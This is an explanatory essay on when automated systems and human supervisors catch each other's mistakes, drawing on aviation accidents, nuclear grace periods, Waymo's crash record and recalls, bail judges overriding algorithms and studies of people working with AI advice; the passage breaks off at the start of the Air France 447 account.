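Nuclear regulators in several countries require designers to show that, in any accident the plant is designed to withstand, operators need not act for a set "grace period", often 30 minutes. During that time, automatic systems must shut down the reactor and start the emergency cooling. Half an hour seems reasonable given THERP's figures, in which the chance that a control-room team fails to diagnose the problem falls a hundredfold between the tenth minute and the thirtieth. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor extends the period to 72 hours by using gravity and natural circulation for cooling.

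The rule means that operators do not have to act, but they still can. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically within minutes. Because of a misleading water-level reading, the operators thought the system was too full, so they cut back the flow, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running.

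Airline pilots are told to follow their collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS, even when a person tells them otherwise. The system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss air traffic controller, who was working alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the DHL crew obeyed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

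German investigators found that the rules on which instruction to follow were inconsistent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, later stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

A controller may still know things that TCAS cannot detect, such as the position of an aircraft without a working transponder. The argument for the rule is that each crew's manoeuvre is safe only if the other crew does the opposite. Consistency does not usually make a response correct, but it is part of what makes the TCAS instructions correct. The rule can fail if one crew disobeys. The version of TCAS used at Überlingen did not reverse its instructions when both planes descended, and engineers later improved that part of the software.

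### When the machine's own input is wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down to keep it from approaching a stall. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too large. Two vanes on the plane's nose measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If the reading was too high while the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose.

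On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the vane in use gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. The captain could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds after he released them, because the reading was still too high. He countered it more than twenty times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off and gave a reading of about 75 degrees. MCAS again pushed the nose down repeatedly, and 157 people died.

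MCAS did what its designers intended for a plane close to a stall, but neither plane was close to one. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a malfunction and stop it, but surprised pilots respond more slowly even to emergencies they have practised. The redesigned software compares readings from the two vanes and disables MCAS if they differ too much. It also prevents MCAS from activating repeatedly in response to one high reading.

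Comparing sensors helps, but it would not have been enough for Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 that already compared three. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the flight, and ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes what happened on October 7, 2008:

1. At 37,000 feet, one of the three units that supply flight data began to send brief false values, or spikes. The other two units continued to work correctly.
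2. The flight control computers had a filter for such errors. If one angle-of-attack reading suddenly departed from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. The filter had a gap. If another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real. The investigators, whom flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes, called the method "generally very effective" apart from this case.
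4. About two minutes after the false data began, two spikes arrived with that spacing. The computers responded as if the plane were close to a stall and pushed its nose down.

The command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. A milder dive followed nearly three minutes later.

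Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the QF72 dive was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Airbus redesigned the software, though the investigators never found out what had triggered the false data. One such dive in 28 million hours is an excellent record, but the fault was also rare. The ATSB identified only two other occasions on which a unit had sent similar data, and neither led to a dive. The computers therefore failed in one of the three known cases of the fault. Three cases are too few for a good estimate, but the failure rate when this fault occurs is clearly far higher than the rate per flight hour.

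A machine can also switch itself off when its inputs disagree, as the autopilot did on Air France flight 447 in 2009. This works only if a crew is ready to take over.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European regulator, EASA, commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. It concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits. Its main concerns were detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet.

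*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a survey, interviews with manufacturers, and two simulator experiments. When a problem cut short the resting pilot's break in one simulator experiment, crews reported difficulty working as a team again, partly because that pilot had just woken up and had been away from the flight for a long time. The experiment did not find that grogginess harmed their performance, but earlier studies suggest that it can last up to 35 minutes. To be safe, the automation and the remaining pilot would need to cope for that long, which is about the length of a nuclear plant's grace period. Reactor designers can often provide that much time, but a fire on board an aircraft may not allow it.

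EASA's conclusion is about missing evidence and does not establish that flights with one pilot at the controls would be more dangerous. For example, Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well the planned systems for briefing a returning pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not provided the details. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members have jobs at stake, and the research does not support a claim that strong. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove the new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots first. This is sensible because those flights would produce data on how the technology performs in unexpected situations while both pilots are there to handle its failures.

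### From foreseen emergencies to unforeseen ones

A machine's past successes in foreseen emergencies are a good guide to how it will perform in unforeseen ones where only the cause is new, because its sensors still measure the danger correctly and its usual response still works. Auto GCAS activates when a jet is about to hit the ground, whether the pilot has blacked out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target, and it would respond the same way to a cause nobody had considered. Similarly, a reactor's emergency pumps can start when the pressure drops, without any diagnosis of where the leak is.

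A machine's past record is a poor guide when an unforeseen event affects its measurements or makes its usual response harmful. Even a long record of MCAS working with a good vane would have been almost no help in predicting what it would do with a broken one. Engineers can and should investigate this by feeding a machine false data, since a single bad sensor is easy to foresee. But they can only test for faults they have thought of. The manufacturer of the Qantas data units had formally analysed how they could fail, but the analysis did not identify the data spikes, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*.

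## What do driverless cars show about common and uncommon situations?

Driverless cars on public streets face faults and surprises that no engineer chose for a test. Over many miles, Waymo's cars have had a much lower crash rate than human drivers, but they have also repeatedly mishandled school buses, closed lanes, a power cut and a police officer's hand signals.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to figures that Waymo updated in September and Clubic reported. Waymo calculates that they had about 183 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the 1,024 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 expected with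 human drivers. The figures include crashes that were other people's fault.

The result depends on how Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done:

1. It takes police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. The second rate is the right one to compare with a fleet that counts each of its own cars' crashes.
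3. It raises the human rate of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of them never reach the police. It makes no such correction for serious crashes.
4. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary a great deal from place to place. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

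These choices are sensible, and the most debatable one, correcting for unreported crashes, doesn't change the conclusion. Without that correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

A company's study of its own product needs an outside check, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers. The researchers read the crash reports that driverless-car companies must send to NHTSA, which until 2025 included events as minor as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a parking lot. For each incident, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it.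 Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles in the period, from 2021 to 2024, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. For crashes with injuries, the two studies agree closely:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
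|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50.0 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The rates in the two studies differ by more than a factor of two. Waymo counts every alleged injury and adds unreported human crashes, while Teoh and colleagues left out minor incidents on Waymo's side and added nothing on the human side. Each study applies roughly the same standard to the cars and the people, so the ratio between them is similar in both. This is good evidence that the reduction doesn't come from one company's choice of method, although both studies rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

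Austin was the exception, where Waymo had 3.60 crashes per million miles, against 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over that distance. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the comparison is almost no evidence of which is safer. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

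The 35% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found in San Francisco is probably too low. Their figures for human drivers cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city itself, which is denser. Crash rates are generally higher in denser areas.

### What the comparison leaves out

Both studies cover only surface streets. Waymo's cars also drove on freeways for part of 2026, but the company says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison. The five areas get hardly any snow. Waymo was operating in 15 cities by September, and a result from five of them may not apply to the rest.

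The benchmark for Waymo's crash rate is the average driver. Waymo would like to use alert drivers instead, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This shows that the software could prevent many deaths. But it doesn't fairly compare the software with an alert driver, because the sample includes only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. Simulating near misses that people escaped would test whether the software would have crashed in those situations.

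Some of the benefit comes from having fewer people in the car. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was inside. But this can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%.

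### Emergencies that a fleet meets every week

The crash record does contain evidence about emergencies. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the roughly 404 that human drivers would have had. The human rate is one every 670,000 miles, or about one every 50 years for someone who drives 13,000 miles a year. For any one person, a driver running a red light is a rare emergency, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week meets such drivers regularly, so its engineers have many examples to learn from.

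The benefit is smaller where the outcome depends more on other people. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the benchmark, and these make up almost half of their injury crashes. In the two-vehicle crashes of this kind that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice and was hit 13 times. A car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, but stopping unexpectedly might make such a crash more likely. The published figures don't distinguish between these two causes.

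Secondary crashes, broadly those that follow an earlier collision between other road users, are closer to the unusual situations that people worry about. Waymo's figures to March 2026 show 17 secondary crashes with an inflated airbag, where human drivers would have had 25. The figures to June show 19 against 30. Waymo doesn't mark either difference as statistically significant, though the June one is borderline. If such crashes occur at random, the March count of 17 could easily come from a true average anywhere between about 10 and 27, a range that includes the 25 for human drivers.

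This is weak evidence of a benefit, but it isn't evidence that the cars do worse than people. In the June figures, secondary crashes with injuries fell by 59%, which Waymo does mark as significant. The cars may also be unable to avoid a vehicle that spins towards them. Still, the overall reduction of 82% doesn't apply equally to every kind of crash. Secondary crashes make up about 24% of Waymo's airbag crashes, whereas they would make up about 7% of human drivers'.

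### A blackout, school buses and closed lanes

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out the traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant for confirmation before it proceeds. So many cars did this at once that the assistants fell behind. Cars stood in the road waiting for answers. Some blocked emergency services, and people had to retrieve some by hand. Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

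Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each deal with one request a minute, and 30 requests arrive every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. On a normal day with 10 requests a minute, the same system would have kept up.

The 7,000 successful crossings show that the cars could usually apply the rule, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of times a car got stuck. Even a high success rate could mean serious disruption. If cars had stalled 350 times, they would have crossed 95% of the dark signals without trouble, but the stalls could have blocked many streets.

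School buses are much more common. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report about a Waymo that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall, which for a driverless fleet usually means a software update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing. The report also says Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, including school buses.

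The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place.

Waymo's cars also made errors around freeway construction. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they drove past warning signs and into construction zones near Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven drove between the cones of a lane closure in the Bay Area. Twelve of the 13 cases fell on two days, which suggests that one closure can lead several cars into the same error. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars entered the construction zones because they sometimes failed to recognise them and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

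Waymo stopped its freeway service, then resumed it in the summer. The eleven closed-lane incidents followed in October and November, three of them on a single day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then banned the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The DMV's reasons included three cars that had entered construction zones in Burlingame and the one that tried to get around the rolling roadblock. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country, and on November 19 it filed recalls over problems with closed lanes and with police hand signals.

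The collision at the junction where an officer was directing traffic happened in May. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished in early November, six months after the crash.

### How both records can be true

Waymo argues that its cars must handle many of the difficult situations that people handle, because otherwise their crash rate would not be so low. This is right about common difficult situations in which a driver's mistake tends to cause a crash, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. But the low crash rate doesn't show that the cars can handle rare situations, which have almost no effect on the overall rate.

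Suppose an unusual situation would have caused one injury crash among human drivers over the 271.3 million miles, but ten among Waymo's cars. The nine extra crashes would raise Waymo's total from 183 to 192 and lower its reduction in injury crashes, compared with human drivers, from 82% to 81%, a change too small for a reader of the figures to notice.

Most of the incidents also never enter the crash record. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries, which counts as an injury crash. A Waymo that drives past a stopped school bus when no child happens to be crossing isn't counted, though the mistake may be worse. A car that delays an ambulance isn't counted either, even if the patient dies. Waymo's comparison also leaves out a crash between two other vehicles that swerve around a stalled Waymo, because it only counts crashes in which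 something touches the Waymo. This rule is reasonable because police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, but it excludes one of the harms that a stationary car is most likely to cause.

The comparison covers only surface streets, so the freeway incidents could not have affected the 82% figure, even if the cars had entered many more closed lanes and hit people in them.

The crash record still matters. The known incidents led to one collision at the police-directed junction and none in the eleven closed lanes, while the cars avoided about 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Delays to emergency services could have caused harm that nobody has traced to a car, but that harm would have to be very large to outweigh the crashes avoided. On the streets where Waymo operates, replacing average drivers with its cars has very probably prevented many injuries. But the average crash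 rate is a poor measure of the different risk that construction workers and fire crews face.

Regulators have started to collect some of the missing information. It would be useful to know how often driverless cars block ambulances and fire crews, and for how long, since NHTSA complained about this in July 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and clear an emergency zone within two minutes of an order to leave, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Two minutes is still a long time for a fire engine to wait, but a blocked road at least counts as a failure under the rule.

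### How do people do in the same situations?

The list of driverless cars' mistakes is long partly because they are scrutinized more closely than people's, so it doesn't by itself show that people handle these situations better. When a person ignores a police officer's signal or drives into a closed lane, usually nobody writes a report unless there is a crash. When a Waymo does it, cameras record the event, and the company may have to issue a recall that covers every car in the fleet.

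School buses are the only case here with a rough estimate of how often human drivers make the same mistake. American school transport officials ask bus drivers to count the vehicles that illegally pass their stopped buses on one day each year, and recent estimates from these counts come to around 40 million illegal passes a year nationwide. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which makes roughly 12 illegal passes per million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At the human rate, they would have illegally passed stopped school buses about 600 times.

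That comparison is crude because it multiplies a single day's count by the length of the school year, and because buses are more common on some streets than others. The right measure would be illegal passes per stopped bus encountered. But the comparison does show that a fleet can commit many violations and still obey this law more often than people do. The stronger complaint against Waymo is that the violations continued after it had announced a fix.

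For the other situations, even a rough rate for human drivers is hard to find. The blackout was a missed chance to compare people with driverless cars, since both used the same junctions on the same day while the signals were out. Video from those junctions could show how many of each went through without stopping and how many held up the traffic behind them. Human drivers might well fail to stop more often but hold up traffic less. A person who is unsure at a dark signal will usually creep forward and make eye contact with other drivers, which is sometimes dangerous but rarely blocks the road for a quarter of an hour.

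Hogan thinks that Waymo's cars are very good in normal conditions but have trouble when something unexpected happens. The incidents fit this description, but they can't establish that the cars are generally worse than people in unexpected situations, because journalists and regulators hear about the surprises that went wrong and almost never about those a car handled sensibly. The same problem arises with airline pilots, since investigators record their errors but hardly anyone counts the times they save a flight.

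### Will software updates close the gap?

The best argument for optimism is that one car's mistake can lead to a fix for the whole fleet. A person who drives into a closed lane may learn not to do it again, but other drivers don't learn from that mistake. Waymo can change the software in every car. If it can permanently fix the way its cars handle each unusual situation after one or two failures, the number of situations they can't handle should keep falling, even if new ones turn up for years.

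The recalls of 2025 and 2026 give mixed support to this argument:

| Situation | Recall filed | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | Software update | Most of the violations under investigation came after it |
| Flooded lanes on faster roads | May 2026 | Tighter weather limits and new maps, with a full remedy to follow | No later outcome known |
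| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | Freeway service stopped, then resumed in the summer | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | Freeway service stopped again, remedy in development | Cars still off freeways in late November |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | Software update, completed November 6 | Too recent to judge |

In two of the five cases, much the same failure came back after Waymo had responded to it. Engineers had certainly anticipated both situations, but the recall reports suggest that part of the difficulty was weighing one good rule against another. For example, a car should avoid hazards on a freeway while also staying out of construction zones. It should not hold up a bus, but it must wait for one with flashing lights. Teaching a car to recognise cones or a stop arm more reliably would not settle which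 rule should take priority, and an update that strengthens one rule may weaken another.

A fix can also cover only some versions of a situation. Software that stores an officer's signal when a passing vehicle hides the officer would have prevented the crash in May, but it might not help if a second officer took over with a different gesture. Rivers reports that the November recalls covered 4,488 cars, up from the 3,871 Waymo recalled in June, and a larger fleet encounters more of these variations.

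The freeway halts, like the tighter weather limits, reduce failures only by keeping the cars away from the situation, so a period without failures afterward would not show that the cars had become any better at handling it.

Waymo's ordinary crash record has improved little recently relative to people. Over the 50.7 million miles that Waymo added between its March and June figures, its cars had about 27 injury crashes, or 0.54 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. The human benchmark was also lower for the added miles, at about 3.2 instead of 3.9, so Waymo's crash rate was about 83% below the benchmark, compared with 82% earlier. The benchmark may have been lower because Waymo was driving in easier places or because it revised the benchmark. Waymo is already so far ahead of average drivers on this measure that it has less room to improve, so the lack of a trend is only weak evidence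 against fleet learning in rare situations.

An update may have helped even if failures continue. If cars met ten times as many closed lanes in the autumn as in the spring, 11 incidents would be a large improvement on 13, but if they met half as many, the cars had become worse. A fair test would compare failures per closed lane, or per stopped school bus, before and after each update. Waymo could probably calculate these rates, because its cars record what they encounter, but the data it offers for download cover miles and crashes.

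## Does a person supervising a machine catch what it misses?

Until a software update fixes a machine's mistakes, the usual safeguard is a person who can override it by replacing its output or action with their own. In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for having such a person. A formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to estimate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the observer should obviously override it.

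Meehl's example works because a broken leg is easy to verify and leaves almost no doubt about the outcome. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. If the observer had noticed only that the professor looked tired at lunch, the formula would probably still predict better than the observer.

Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quoted, objected to applying group statistics to individuals. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from that group has an 80% chance of reoffending. Someone who knew everything about the delinquent could certainly make a better prediction than the statistic allows. But someone who knows only the statistic will be right most often by predicting that every such delinquent will reoffend, and extra knowledge helps only if the person can tell which parts of it matter.

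Experts are worse at catching what a formula misses than one might expect. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared formulas with experts in predicting health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, even though an interview might reveal something the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg.

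Grove's studies mostly compared a formula alone with an expert alone. A supervisor has an easier job, since they can accept the formula's answer in ordinary cases and step in only for exceptions.

### When an override pays

Suppose that 2% of cases are exceptions, in which the formula is wrong, and that it is right in all the others. A supervisor overrides it in 80% of the exceptions and 5% of the ordinary cases. In 1,000 cases, that gives:

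| | Exceptions | Ordinary cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor overrides | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Supervisor accepts | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 overrides, about a quarter, are right. The formula alone would make 20 mistakes, but the formula and the supervisor together make 53.

The supervisor may still be worth having. Let *V* be the benefit of catching an exception and *C* the harm of a needless override. Overriding does more good than harm if 16*V* > 49*C*, so the benefit of catching an exception must be more than about three times the harm of a needless override. The benefit is far greater than that if the supervisor is stopping a car that might drive into a crowd. If a missed exception and a needless override are equally harmful, as they might be in sorting routine applications, the supervisor does more harm than good.

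This supervisor would gain more from avoiding needless overrides than from catching more exceptions. Catching all 20 exceptions would raise the share of overrides that are correct only to 29%. Cutting needless overrides from 5% of ordinary cases to 1% would raise it to 62%. But it is hard to learn when not to override, because a supervisor who steps in often can't find out what would have happened otherwise.

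### What bail judges do with their discretion

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided that problem. They examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest. An algorithm estimated this risk from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

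A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply by releasing more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done, since someone in jail can't miss a court date. The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone whose risk score was below a given level. The researchers extended the trend across judges to the point where all of those defendants go free, and used the result to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed on its own.

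The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. These figures depend on the extrapolation, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extrapolated in other ways or changed the definition of misconduct. Without the random assignment, the same records would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

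The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They probably did better because of how they used information that the algorithm left out. The researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed this model of themselves, so the other information they considered helped, while the weaker judges did worse than the model, so the other information they considered added mostly noise.

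In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release.

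So some judges can spot broken legs in bail cases. Letting only those judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably. The judges also had little chance to notice anything unusual, since they generally decided from a written report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. A supervisor who can see the scene and ask questions might do better, although Grove's finding about interviews gives reason to doubt it.

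Judges don't decide whether to override a recommendation purely on what they believe, either. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. A plausible reason is that a judge who releases someone against advice takes more of the blame if it goes badly. Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

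### People working with AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI system was better than the person, adding the person usually didn't help.

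The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. When people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments tested the same arrangement on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
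| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, and the results are consistent with this. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45 ≈ 0.88) and 95% of the time on the birds. A person who always knew which answer to trust would reach those scores. The bird-watchers came within five points of theirs, but the review readers fell 19 points short, often choosing the wrong answer when a correct one was available.

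This finding counts against having people supervise machines that outperform them, which is increasingly the usual case. In over 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision, and neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Dividing the task in advance, so that the person and the machine each do only the part they are good at, might work better. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

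However, average accuracy is the wrong measure of a supervisor whose job is to prevent rare disasters. The supervisor in the table of overrides lowers accuracy from 98% to 94.7%, and would count as a failure in such an experiment even if catching each of the 16 exceptions saved a life. To test whether people catch a machine's worst mistakes, an experiment has to show them those mistakes. The experiments also covered only the tasks researchers chose, often with students or people recruited online, and their results varied widely.

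Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment its researchers ran with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant looked at the vital signs and laboratory results of ten patients and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. For some patients, they also saw an AI prediction, the AI's notes on relevant data, or both. The researchers deliberately included cases in which the prediction was badly wrong.

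Accurate AI predictions improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which is possible if the score can be negative. For instance, a score that measures how much more concern people show for emergency patients than for other patients is negative when they show more concern for the others.

The participants had all the data they needed to disagree with the AI, and sometimes its own notes were evidence against its prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, led participants to disregard everything else. They failed to correct the AI's errors, and in the worst cases they did worse than they would have without the AI.

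As with Waymo's crash rate, a good average could easily hide this. If the AI is wrong mainly about patients with an unusual illness, it makes care worse in exactly the cases for which the hospital kept a nurse in charge. Most of the participants were students. Experienced nurses might resist bad advice better, but the study's twelve nurses were too few to tell.

### Ironies of automation

Judges and nurses at least look at every case. Someone who supervises an autopilot or a chemical plant may have nothing to do for months and then have to take over within seconds. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this handover, the transfer of control from a machine to a person, is so difficult:

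1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them.
2. Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. But operators take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.
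3. Knowledge fades as well, and people develop it only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience.
4. The operator has no up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Anyone who has to act immediately must do so without it.
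5. Constant watching can't solve this, because even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.
6. If the machine makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can handle, the operator can't check them as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, even though the company may have installed the machine because human judgement wasn't good enough.
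7. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training can teach only general strategies for dealing with one. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice operators get at work, and the more training they need.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator takes over late and in a worse situation. Bainbridge therefore thought that automatic systems should fail obviously.

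This argument is mainly about industrial plants and draws on a small number of studies. Supervision can fail because a person doesn't notice a problem, or notices it but doesn't know what to do. An alarm can largely prevent the first failure but helps much less with the second, as the crash of Air France flight 447 showed.

### Air France flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. According to the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected.

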